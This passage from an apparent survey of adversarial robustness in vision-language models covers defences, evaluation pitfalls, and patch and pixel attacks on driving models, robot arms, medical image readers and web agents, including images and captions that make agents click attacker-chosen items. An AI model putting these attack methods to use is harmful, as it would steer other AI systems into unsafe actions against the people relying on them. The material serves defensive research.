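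Rival teams can also get very different results for the same defence. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced TGA-ZSR and reported a 23.84% gain over FARE in accuracy under attack. When Waseda and colleagues trained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet and tested it at ε = 4, it scored 10.3%, compared with 21.8% for TeCoA. The training data and the attack differed between the two studies, so the result shows that the gain depends on the setting, not that the original figure was wrong.

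Two recent papers change the training recipe. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced labelled photographs with a million image-text pairs from the web, used CLIP's original matching loss, and reported better results than earlier methods on 14 datasets. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adjusts for each picture the limit on how far its embedding may drift.

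Making the image encoder robust does not protect the text encoder. In *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025), FARE also worked on larger image encoders at ε = 2, but CLIP's text encoder remained vulnerable to single-character changes. Fine-tuning the text encoder in a similar way raised its accuracy on attacked news texts from 44.5% to 63.3%.

### The cost on ordinary pictures

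The FARE encoder trained at ε = 4 lost 12 points of accuracy overall on unaltered pictures, but the loss was very uneven. On satellite photographs, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. LLaVA also became more prone to false descriptions of unaltered pictures. Its score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in the picture, fell from 84.5 to 76.3.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. Suppose a share $q$ of all pictures is attacked at ε = 4 and every mistake is equally harmful. The robust encoder then gives more correct answers overall only if $32.4q > 12(1-q)$, which means more than 27% of the pictures must be attacked, a rate few services face. But a mistake chosen by an attacker may be far more harmful than an ordinary one. If one picture in a thousand is attacked, the robust encoder is the better choice when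 a mistake under attack is at least 370 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. That is plausible for a payment check but probably not for a photo album.

In April 2026, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues published *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, an audit that makes the trade-off look worse. They tested 22 models, including four FARE and two TeCoA encoders, on pictures that are hard for reasons other than small pixel changes. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that an older classifier gets wrong, although people recognise about 90% of them. RTA-100 contains photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, such as a cat with a label that reads "dog". A third set contains generated pictures of animals in odd situations.

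The robust encoders scored lower than ordinary CLIP on ImageNet-A (34.17%), RTA-100 (31.6%) and most of the natural variations. Jia and colleagues suggest that training against synthetic perturbations doesn't protect models against natural ones and may even make them more vulnerable.

The audit compares groups of models, not each robust encoder with the CLIP version it came from, so differences in size could explain part of the gap. It also tests encoders with added components instead of complete assistants, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the FARE results are consistent with the audit's. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, accuracy fell from 87.9% for CLIP to 85.5% after training at ε = 2 and 80.2% at ε = 4. The RTA-100 result matters most for security because an attacker can use a misleading label to choose what the model identifies, and a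 defence against invisible alterations may make this much simpler attack easier.

### Why a black-box test can flatter a defence

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested transfer at ε = 4. They prepared untargeted adversarial images on OpenFlamingo and LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, then showed them to LLaVA with a robust one. These are the CIDEr scores on COCO, where a low score means that the attack worked:

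| Encoder in the victim | Unaltered | Prepared on OpenFlamingo | Prepared on ordinary LLaVA | Prepared on the victim itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| FARE, trained at ε = 2 | 109.9 | 115.9 | 115.5 | 31.0 |
| FARE, trained at ε = 4 | 102.4 | 108.8 | 105.3 | 40.9 |

An attack on the FARE-defended model itself cuts its score by more than half. This weakness does not show up in tests with transferred images, where the FARE encoders score even higher than on unaltered pictures. The higher scores are probably due to the attack tests using a sample of 500 photographs, while the clean tests used all of them.

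The transfer test ranks the two defences in the wrong order, so a provider who relied on it would choose the weaker one. The encoder trained at ε = 2 does better on this test and describes images better in general, but it resists direct attacks less well.

The likely reason is that fine-tuning changes which pixel patterns the encoder responds to, so the defended encoder ignores the ones used in an image prepared on ordinary CLIP. An attacker who uses a robust encoder as the surrogate should do better, and the FARE encoders are free to download. Schlarmann and colleagues didn't test whether images prepared on one robust encoder fool another, which would be the most informative black-box test of this defence.

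A weak attack can also make a defence look stronger than it is, even when the attacker has full access to the model. When Schlarmann and colleagues ran their targeted attack on undefended LLaVA at ε = 2, it succeeded in 59.3% of cases after 500 rounds and 100% after 10,000. A useless defence tested with only 500 rounds would therefore have seemed to stop about four attacks in ten. In another comparison, OpenFlamingo with a FARE encoder had a CIDEr score of 67.9 under an older attack but only 30.4 under a new one, which was also nearly eight times as fast.

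### Defences that run with the model

Some defences process each incoming picture without changing the model's weights. The simplest compress the picture or add random noise to try to destroy the adversarial alteration while keeping the content. Purification uses a generative model to rebuild a clean version of the picture. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) proposes a counterattack, in which the defender adds their own perturbation before classifying the picture. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) uses the drift of the embedding under strong noise to control such defences. These methods are attractive because they need no retraining, but Xing and colleagues still consider fine-tuning the most effective approach.

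Defences have had mixed results against attackers who haven't prepared for them. JPEG compression clearly weakened M-Attack-V2 on Gemini 2.5 but not on GPT-4o. In Zhao and colleagues' sunflower example, adding enough random noise restored the true description.

An attacker who expects such processing can include it in the search. If $T_1, \dots, T_K$ are random versions of the processing, such as different noise patterns, and $s$ is the similarity to the target, the attacker solves

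$$\underset{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s\big(T_k(x+\delta)\big).$$

The altered image has to work on average over all the versions, just as M-Attack-V2's images have to work over many crops. This averaging takes more computation, and the best alteration may be less effective than it would be without the defence. But a test without this step can't show how much protection would remain against an attacker who uses it.

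Other defences only hide the gradient. For example, a service might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before encoding the picture. Changing a value from 114 to 115 then has no effect, since both become 112. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't use it to decide how to change the image. A query attack that uses very faint noise also gets no useful information from the model's responses. The model is still vulnerable, because changing a value from 119 to 121 moves the rounded value from 112 to 128. An attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, or prepare the image on a surrogate without rounding.

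### The case for adaptive attacks

Carlini and colleagues argue that testers should try adaptive attacks on a defence, designed with full knowledge of how it works. They borrow the principle from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except a secret key is public. A defender may therefore keep the random numbers secret, but not the method. Resistance to attacks that existed before the defence is weak evidence of robustness, since the defender could have designed it to stop those attacks.

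They also recommend checks for hidden gradients. An attack with full access should do at least as well as a transfer attack, and with an unlimited budget it should always succeed. FARE easily passes the first check, because direct attacks did far more damage than transferred ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, a main reason researchers regard adversarial training as the most effective defence is that it resists adaptive attacks.

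One can reply that outsiders lack such knowledge, since a commercial provider doesn't publish its defences and an attacker can't design around a step they don't know exists. A black-box test with ordinary surrogates may therefore give the more realistic estimate of how many of today's attacks would succeed.

But that answer holds only while the attacker doesn't know which defence the provider uses. Providers are likely to use published methods, of which there are few, and an attacker can prepare images that survive several of them at once. Queries can also reveal a defence, for example if the model gives the same answer to pictures that differ only in fine detail. Once a method leaks, the provider may have to replace it in every product. A provider therefore needs scores both for attackers who don't know the defence and for those who do. LLaVA with the FARE encoder trained at ε = 2 scores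 115.5 when attackers use ordinary CLIP and 31.0 when they have the same encoder.

### What randomized smoothing can guarantee

Every result so far depends on a particular attack, and a better one could lower it. Randomized smoothing instead gives a proof that no alteration below a certain size can change the answer, whatever the attacker knows. The defender makes many copies of the picture, adds different Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common class. If a noisy copy gets that class with probability $p$ greater than one half, the answer can't change as long as the alteration's ℓ2 length is below

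$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The ℓ2 length is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

The formula comes from the case where a flat boundary separates the noisy copies that get the right class from all the others. If $p = 0.99$, the picture lies 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary. An alteration of length $r$ straight towards the boundary lowers the probability of the right class to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $R$. A flat boundary is the worst case, because the probability falls no faster with any other arrangement that has the same $p$.

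With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, on a colour scale from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. An attacker with the usual budget of ε = 8 can change all 150,528 values by 8/255, which gives an alteration of length

$$\tfrac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2.$$

That is 21 times the guaranteed radius. The guarantee covers a change of 148 levels to a single colour value, or of 8 levels to about 340 values. If the attacker changes every value equally, the guarantee covers less than 0.4 of a level per value, which is smaller than any change an ordinary image file can store.

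More noise would increase the radius, but reaching 12.2 at the same $p$ would take a $\sigma$ of about 5.2, five times the whole range from black to white, which would make the picture unrecognisable. A higher $p$ helps only a little, because the defender has to estimate it from samples. Even if 100,000 copies all got the same class, the radius at 99.9% confidence would be only about 0.95, and each picture would require 100,000 runs of the encoder.

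The method suits CLIP when CLIP chooses from a fixed list of classes. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ amounts to about 64 colour levels, far more than in most of the photographs CLIP was trained on, so CLIP would probably be less accurate on the noisy copies. Placing a denoiser in front of the encoder can help. Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, can do this job because they are trained to remove noise. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses text-to-image diffusion models to make zero-shot classification robust without the large training set that TeCoA needs. A better denoiser raises $p$, but the formula still limits the radius.

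For a model that writes captions, the defender must first decide which captions count as the same answer. Two noisy copies of a dog photograph may produce "a dog on a lawn" and "a brown dog outside". If these count as different answers, no single answer might reach a probability of one half. Grouping captions by whether they mention a dog solves this, but the guarantee then covers only whether a dog is mentioned, not the rest of the description.

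## Trials in driving, robotics, medicine and web agents

A false description causes harm only if a person or a machine acts on it. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* starts with a picture of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?", which the open model PaliGemma 2 answers with "stop". The attacker knows the complete model and the exact question and can change any pixel, so this is a full-access attack.

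Before it answers, the model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The attack raises the logit of "go" relative to that of "stop". After 4 rounds "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8, but "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1 after 8 rounds and by 13.7 to 5.6 after 20. A token's probability is proportional to $e^{\text{logit}}$, so after 20 rounds "go" was more than 3,000 times as likely as "stop". The same method also made the model answer "eject", which software written for only two answers may not handle. NVIDIA didn't connect the model to a vehicle, so the trial doesn't show whether the attack would cause an accident.

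### Why a camera calls for a patch

To add faint noise to everything a car's camera sees, an attacker would have to break into the camera or repaint the road and the sky. Most physical attacks use a patch instead, which changes a small area as strongly as the attacker likes:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x \odot (1-M) + p \odot M$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $M$ is 1 where the patch covers the picture and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The patch's area replaces the budget ε as the limit. People can see the patch, so it has to pass for an advertisement or a sticker.

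The printer, the weather and the camera change the patch in ways the attacker doesn't control. It looks smaller from a distance and distorted from an oblique angle, and shadows and the camera's processing alter its colours. NVIDIA also made a patch for the traffic light, but found it so sensitive to placement that it would be unlikely to work as a real sticker.

Distance alone removes most of an adversarial poster's detail. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, simulated a one-square-metre poster on a bus shelter. Ten metres before the crosswalk, it took up 5–7% of the camera image's width. Dolphins, one of the driving models they tested, uses the CLIP encoder ViT-L/14 with 336 × 336 pixel images. If the model shrinks the whole frame to that size, a poster designed with 512 pixels per side becomes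 17 to 24 pixels wide, less than two of the encoder's 14-pixel squares.

### Optimising over simulated views

The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EoT). It averages over simulated views, much as an adaptive attack averages over random versions of a defence's processing:

$$\underset{p}{\arg\max}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s\big(A(x_k,\,p,\,t_k)\big)$$

The function $A$ pastes the patch into scene $x_k$ after a random change $t_k$ to the patch's size, angle or brightness, and $s$ measures how close the model's response is to the attacker's goal. The attacker draws $K$ new views in every round and follows the average gradient. Suppose raising one value would improve the score by 0.04 in a near view and 0.01 in a side view, but reduce it by 0.08 in a dim one. The average change is −0.01, so the attack lowers the value, even though raising it would improve the score in two of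 the three views.

EoT prepares a patch only for the kinds of variation it simulates. Fernandez and colleagues shifted the picture by up to 5 pixels and changed its brightness by up to 10%, which covers little of how the picture changes as a car approaches from 30 metres to 10. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers much more variation by training a camouflage pattern for cars on 6,000 simulated images, taken from two distances, eight directions and three camera angles. But the camera angles range from 22.5° to 67.5°, and a dashboard camera usually views other cars from much closer to the horizontal.

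### Driving

The most direct evidence that attacks cause wrong actions comes from tests with two small robotic vehicles on a purpose-built track. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put printed patches on a stop sign and on a vehicle that blocked the way. The vision-language model Dolphins generated commands such as "Keep going straight" from images of the scene, and a second language model converted them to wheel speeds and steering angles.

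CAD is a transfer attack prepared on CLIP, and any driving error counts as a success. GPT-4o first generates a driving mistake, then describes what the car would have to misperceive to make it. CAD moves the picture's embedding towards that false description, much as MF-it does, and away from the original picture. It also tries to reverse CLIP's classification of the scene as safe or unsafe.

In this small trial, the vehicles completed 13 of 18 runs without a collision when there were no patches, but only 2 of 18 with patches. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about 1 in 2,000 such experiments. In one run a vehicle drove past the stop sign, and in another a vehicle hit the obstacle.

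The runs with the patch were compared only with runs without one, so it's unclear how much the optimised pattern mattered. A sticker with an ordinary picture might also hide part of a stop sign or confuse Dolphins. A third set of runs with such stickers would settle this.

Wang and colleagues also attacked LMDrive, a model that drives in the simulator CARLA. This time CAD added noise to the camera images, limited to 0.1 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, or about 25 colour levels. The driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, fell from 49.3 to 40.0. LMDrive was far from reliable even without an attack, completing 59% of the route on average, and the attack lowered this to 55%. As Fernandez and colleagues note, LMDrive also uses LiDAR, which measures distances with lasers. CAD changed only the camera images, and LiDAR didn't prevent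 the damage, though it may have reduced it.

Fernandez and colleagues studied a targeted query attack in two simulated driving scenes. In one, a poster on a bus shelter was meant to make the model advise the driver to accelerate while a pedestrian was crossing. In the other, a billboard was meant to make it advise a right turn into a concrete barrier. The three driving models gave the attacker's chosen advice in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with inappropriate advice in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames at baseline. The errors lasted for 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames. At the study's sampling rate of two frames per second, that is over three seconds, in which a car at 30 km/h travels about 26 metres. A system that waits for several frames to agree would therefore not filter out these errors. The rates measure only the models' advice, so any resulting collision is an inference.

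The attack starts from random noise and estimates gradients in nearly the same way as MF-tt, except that it tries each noise pattern in both directions. With 20 patterns over 150 rounds, this takes 6,000 queries per patch, the figure Fernandez and colleagues give. But they also average each score over five simulated views. If each view needs its own query, the total is 30,000.

Twenty patterns are also very few for a poster with 786,432 colour values. By the estimate used earlier for MF-tt, the cosine between the estimated and the true gradient would be about 0.005. It's surprising that such a weak search succeeds in three quarters of frames. An unoptimised poster of random noise would be the right control, because any strange poster might disturb these models.

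Other driving studies test only the model's text output, without letting it control a car. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) pasted patches into 992 photographs from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, to make models report a stop sign where there was none. They prepared the patches using surrogate models and asked GPT-4o to suggest places where someone could plausibly attach one. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of pictures with GPT-4o, 26.1% with GPT-4.1 and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. Such an error could cause a collision if it made a car brake.

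In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) altered driving videos and compared the models' answers before and after the attack by how many words they shared. By this measure, they fooled Qwen2.5-VL in 84.2% of cases on one collection of videos, and Dolphins in 46.2%. They point out that "slow down" and "reduce speed" are the same instruction, but this measure treats them as completely different because they share no words. The rates are therefore an unreliable guide to what a car would do.

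### Robot arms

Vision-language-action (VLA) models control a robot without describing what they see. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) explains that the robot takes a picture, the model produces tokens that stand for actions, and a decoder turns each token into one of a fixed set of movement values. These models produce no caption for an attacker to falsify or a person to check, so CLIP scores and keyword rates can't be used to measure attacks on them.

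Attackers place a patch where the robot's camera can see it. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) looks for a single patch of limited area that disturbs the robot across many scenes and placements. Robots may use more than one camera, so the attack in *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) simulates how the patch looks from two viewpoints at once, including when an object hides part of it. Both attacks aim to make the robot deviate from its normal behaviour in any direction.

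*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tests a harder goal, which is to cause a particular action whenever the patch is in view. It considers both attackers with full access to the model and attackers who can only submit pictures and instructions and receive the predicted movements. Movements are probably more useful to a query attack than captions, because a movement can shift slightly towards the target when a caption would stay the same.

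Those methods rely on simulated views or on many recorded scenes, and simulation leaves out some of the camera noise and mechanical variation of a real arm. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, ran experiments in simulation and on real robots. Their attacker sees only the start of the robot's movement and makes one fixed patch for the rest. They measured the effect on the robot's actions and report significantly lower task success. But their attack uses the model's internal attention maps to place the patch, which a black-box attacker couldn't do. Making a robot fail to pick up a cup is also much less dangerous than making it perform a movement the attacker chose.

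### Medical images

Robustness tests in medicine usually start from a finished image file. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) includes a case study with 100 chest X-rays, 25 each of normal lungs, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity. The model had to act as a radiologist and identify which of these each X-ray showed. Pixel changes prepared on other encoders caused it to give wrong diagnoses. The case study did not test whether such errors would lead to missed or unnecessary treatment.

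In medicine, it matters a great deal which mistake the attacker causes. *VSF-Med* (2025) describes an earlier targeted attack that made a model overlook a critical pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which can need immediate treatment. *When Background Matters* (2026) shows wrong diagnoses from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on many kinds of scan, but its examples are labelled "adversarial text perturbations", so they aren't evidence about pixel changes.

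An attacker also needs access to the file. A scanner normally sends its pictures over the hospital's network to an archive, where a viewing station or a model fetches them. Someone could alter the file on the network, in the archive or in the software that converts it for the model. All three require access to hospital systems, and an intruder with that access could also swap two patients' scans or edit the written report. The main advantage of a faint alteration is that a doctor who opens the picture may see nothing wrong. An outsider can avoid breaking in by submitting their own altered scan, for example to an insurer, but this limits whom they can harm.

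Doctors may notice changes that the perturbation budget, ε, is meant to keep invisible. Radiologists often stretch a narrow range of brightness over the whole screen to see faint structures. If they stretch a quarter of the range, a change of 8 levels looks like one of 32. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) argues that a small change in pixel values isn't necessarily a clinically plausible one. Conversely, a plausible but false shadow on a lung may exceed ε and so fall outside the usual tests.

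Whether a doctor catches the error also depends on how the hospital uses the model. A radiologist who reads every scan before seeing the model's answer can overrule it. If the hospital uses the model to rank which scans doctors read first, a false "normal" means the scan is read later.

### Web agents with and without a captioner

A web agent reads pages and clicks on a user's behalf, often from screenshots. It is easy to attack because any seller can upload a product picture, and the file doesn't have to be printed. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, using a sandbox with a shop, a classifieds site and a forum. Their attacker alters one picture within ε = 16, affecting less than 5% of the screenshot. Across the 200 tasks, the attacker's goals include getting the agent to put the attacker's product in the cart or report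 a false colour. A script checks the final state of the site or the agent's answer.

Some agents first have a separate, small captioning model describe each picture in words. Captions improve performance on ordinary tasks, but they also give the attacker another model to fool. These are the results for agents based on GPT-4o:

| Source of captions | Attacker's access | False captions | Attacker's goal reached |
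|---|---|---|---|
| Separate open captioner | Full access to the captioner | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o itself | None, transfer from four CLIP encoders | 38% | 19% |
| No captions | None, transfer from four CLIP encoders | – | 10% |

The attacker could make the open captioner produce almost any text. One false caption described a jet ski and added that it was the cheapest item on the page, and others contained commands. This worked almost as well as writing commands into the product's text, which succeeded in 40% of tasks. GPT-4V, an older model, was much more likely to follow such text, and the attack on its captioner succeeded in 67% of tasks.

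About a third of the false captions from the open captioner led to the attacker's goal, compared with half of those from GPT-4o. The two attacks used different target texts, so this difference doesn't show that GPT-4o's captions were more persuasive. The transfer attack aimed at short descriptions such as "a white cellphone".

Without captions, the altered picture has to work as a small part of a large screenshot. Wu and colleagues studied this in a simplified test with four pictures on a blank page. The attack succeeded 29% of the time with a picture 128 pixels wide on a page of 2,048, and 55% of the time with 256 pixels on a page of 512. When text beside the picture correctly described the original, the rates fell to 13% and 38%.

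Adding a second model to check an agent's actions can make an attack less or more successful. Wu and colleagues added an evaluator, which reviews the agent's actions and can make it try again. The attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25% when the evaluator received a true caption, but rose to 36% when it received the same false caption as the agent, because it approved more bad actions and rejected some good ones. By the same reasoning, a second camera that sees the same adversarial patch is a weaker safeguard than a sensor the patch can't affect.

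All these rates come from tasks chosen because an agent could complete them without an attack. Each test also starts on the page with the altered picture, so the rates measure the risk once the agent sees the picture, and the risk per shopping trip would be lower.

### From the model's answer to the click

The agent's software labels the items on a page, the model answers with something like "Click [21]", and the software then looks up which item has that label. If the page loads in a different order, label 21 may belong to another product. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore counted an attack as successful only if the browser clicked the attacker's item. When they adapted the method of Wu and colleagues to their own tasks and agents, it succeeded in 8.9% to 15.6% of cases.

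The WebMirage attack applies the idea of EoT to web pages. While optimising a picture, it repeatedly moves the picture and changes the products around it. It optimises the picture for only the few tokens in the model's answer that determine the click, and ignores the parts that the software discards, such as the explanation. With ε = 16, it succeeded in 85.4% to 96.2% of cases on pages used to prepare the attack. On new arrangements of the page, its success rates against one agent fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points.

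Against that agent, 90.0% of attacks produced the wrong click, and 86.9% went on to the final outcome, such as a purchase or booking. The agent rarely corrected the mistake in later steps. Most runs that stopped early did so because of pop-ups, login pages or loading errors.

WebMirage needs full access to the agent's code and model while preparing the picture. It still succeeded in 81% to 94% of cases on close relatives of the attacked model, but in only 4.5% to 23.8% on other model families. The high rates therefore apply to agents built on open models and are weak evidence about those built on closed ones. Han and colleagues also swapped the pictures inside their own browser instead of uploading them. A site that compresses uploads would weaken the attack somewhat, since JPEG compression cut its average success from 91.9% to 75.2%.

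Some agents can operate a whole computer, so attacks on them can do more harm. *MIP against Agent* (2025) reports that altered regions of a screen made such agents take harmful actions during harmless tasks, and that the same altered region worked with different user requests and screen layouts.

### When a false description predicts a wrong action

| Trial | What the attacker changes | Access to the victim | Goal | Result | Harm |
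|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vehicles, Wang and colleagues | Printed patches on a sign and an obstacle | None | Any driving error | Completed runs fell from 72% to 11% | Measured on a test track |
| Simulated roads, Fernandez and colleagues | A poster or billboard | Answers to at least 6,000 queries | Chosen unsafe advice | 73.5–76.0% of frames | Inferred from advice |
| Driving photographs, Guo and colleagues | A patch pasted into the file | None | A false stop sign | 14.5–40.3% on three commercial models | Inferred from text |
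| Robots, Wang and colleagues | A fixed patch in the camera's view | Model internals, start of the run | Failure of the task | Lower task success | Failed tasks measured, injury inferred |
| Chest X-rays, *Grounding-Driven Attack* | The image file | None | A wrong diagnosis | Wrong diagnoses in a set of 100 X-rays | Inferred from text |
| Web agents, Wu and colleagues | One product picture | Full for the captioner, otherwise none | A chosen action or false answer | 10–31% with GPT-4o | Measured in a sandbox |
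| Web agents, Han and colleagues | One picture on the page | Full | A chosen click | 85.4–96.2% | Measured in a controlled browser |

An attack's success rate on captions is most informative when the agent's actions depend on the captions. If 38% of an agent's captions are false and the attacker has no other way to influence it, at most 38% of its actions can follow a false caption. The actual rate was half that. Measuring the captions is still useful to a developer, because a low rate of false captions guarantees a low rate of actions hijacked through them.

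An attack's effect on one model's answers may not predict its effect on another model's driving. Wang and colleagues ran the same eleven attacks on Dolphins, which answered questions about road scenes, and on LMDrive, which drove in a simulator. Ranking the attacks by damage in each test gives a rank correlation of about −0.01, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The Set-level Guidance Attack came ninth on questions but second in driving, while AnyAttack came second on questions and seventh in driving. CAD came first in both. The two tests used different models, and the driving scores varied a lot between runs, so the two effects may still be related within a single system.

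An attack can also make the attacker's command more likely without changing what the agent does. When Han and colleagues tested an image prepared on Phi-3 Vision against LLaVA-1.5, the average probability of each token in the command rose from about 28% to 41%. The agent clicked where the attacker wanted in only 4.5% of cases, because another answer usually remained more likely.

A low targeted success rate can understate the risk. On LLaVA-1.5, for example, Chain of Attack produced far more unrelated descriptions than chosen ones. An unrelated description is mostly useless to a seller who wants a particular product in the cart, but almost any wrong description may be enough to cause harm when a car is approaching a pedestrian. There is also little time to correct the error. A car travelling at 85 km/h passes a billboard 3.4 seconds after it becomes visible at 80 metres, whereas a shopper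 can check the cart before paying.

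## What real attackers do and how to choose a threat model

Most of these trials assume an attacker who optimises pixels or patches. Zhao and colleagues claim to test VLMs in the "most realistic and high-risk setting", by which they mean black-box access, a chosen target, a small perturbation budget and a question the attacker can't change.

Zhao and colleagues describe the black-box setting as the most realistic and high-risk. The highest risk comes from an attacker with full access, who can do everything a black-box attacker can and more. Whether the black-box setting is the most realistic depends on what attackers do in practice, and Zhao and colleagues cite possible harms, such as manipulated robots, but no recorded attacks.

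### What the records show

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine-learning systems. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then got data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords). In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found decades-old evasion tricks.

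This sample could easily miss these attacks because it contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. A well-optimised page would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so no expert would see it. Apruzzese and colleagues leave open whether real attackers compute gradients, writing, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that evasion, the use of altered inputs to fool a model, occurs in practice. But the respondents seemed more worried about ordinary security problems such as access control and botnets. Evasion also includes tricks as simple as misspelling a word to get past a spam filter, so these reports aren't evidence that attackers optimise pixels.

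MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, publishes case studies of attacks on AI in a resource called ATLAS. Some involve optimised inputs, but the clearest examples come from security testers. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a copy of an ATLAS record, describes testers who had the target model and its data, prepared adversarial inputs offline and then used them to fool the live service. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes a targeted physical attack on a commercial service by MITRE's own testers.

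ATLAS also includes real crimes, such as an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system that MITRE reports caused losses of over $77 million. This is probably the case that *Case Studies Page*, an early list of ATLAS cases, calls a "Camera Hijack Attack". An attacker who controls the camera feed can show the system any picture, so they don't need faint noise.

These records also use the term "adversarial example" loosely. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* reports that analysts found adversarial examples in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. This may be the case that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, in which the attackers used old tricks.

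None of these sources documents a hostile use of a faint pixel alteration against a VLM, but that is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. The database search dates from 2022, before most VLM assistants existed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work by Apruzzese for its statement that there is no concrete evidence of gradient-based attacks on network intrusion detectors. ATLAS had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020 when Trend Micro, a security company, announced its own contribution.

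Attacks are probably under-reported because a false caption looks like an ordinary mistake, and the victim may not keep the picture. Companies may also prefer to report incidents privately. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a scheme that shares anonymised incident data among trusted contributors, who could therefore know of a case that is missing from public records.

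The less often attacks lead to public reports, the weaker the evidence from a lack of public cases. If one attack in 100 leads to a report, the chance of seeing no report after $n$ independent attacks is $0.99^n$, which is 37% for 100 attacks and 5% for 300. If only one in 10,000 does, even 5,000 attacks would leave no public record 61% of the time. The lack of cases is therefore better evidence against widespread use than against a few careful attackers.

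### How much access attackers have

Black-box access describes a public chat service well, because anyone can query it but its weights are secret. Access to other systems varies much more. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a later survey by some of the same researchers as the 2022 one, asked 271 practitioners how many queries their systems allowed. The table compares their answers with the number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks needed.

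| Queries allowed | Share of respondents | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, as do MF-tt and VISTA-Victim. Few respondents set their query limit in that range, but about 24% allow at least 1,000 queries, so these attacks would be possible on roughly a quarter of the systems. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* recommends more research on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries or work without seeing any outputs. In 7.4% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but not see the outputs, which leaves only transfer attacks.

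These figures are from mid-2023 and are based on practitioners' reports about their own systems. The recruiters excluded people who only worked with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey is more informative about a company's in-house model than about a public assistant.

Even when a system allows many queries, the attacker may learn little from them. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's multi-layered spam detection, where the first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks such as repeated queries, and the system doesn't return its result immediately. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that query attacks on commercial image classifiers are less effective than research papers suggest, and attributes this to common mistakes in how the papers test them. That criticism doesn't apply to transfer tests run directly on commercial VLMs.

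Calling an attacker "black-box" can also understate what they know. Outsiders could access both the model and its inputs in only 4.1% of the surveyed cases, but 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tuned third-party models. If such a model is public, an attacker who guesses which one a company used can download most of the system. This matters for VLMs because many use a published image encoder.

### Which mistake pays, and who writes the question

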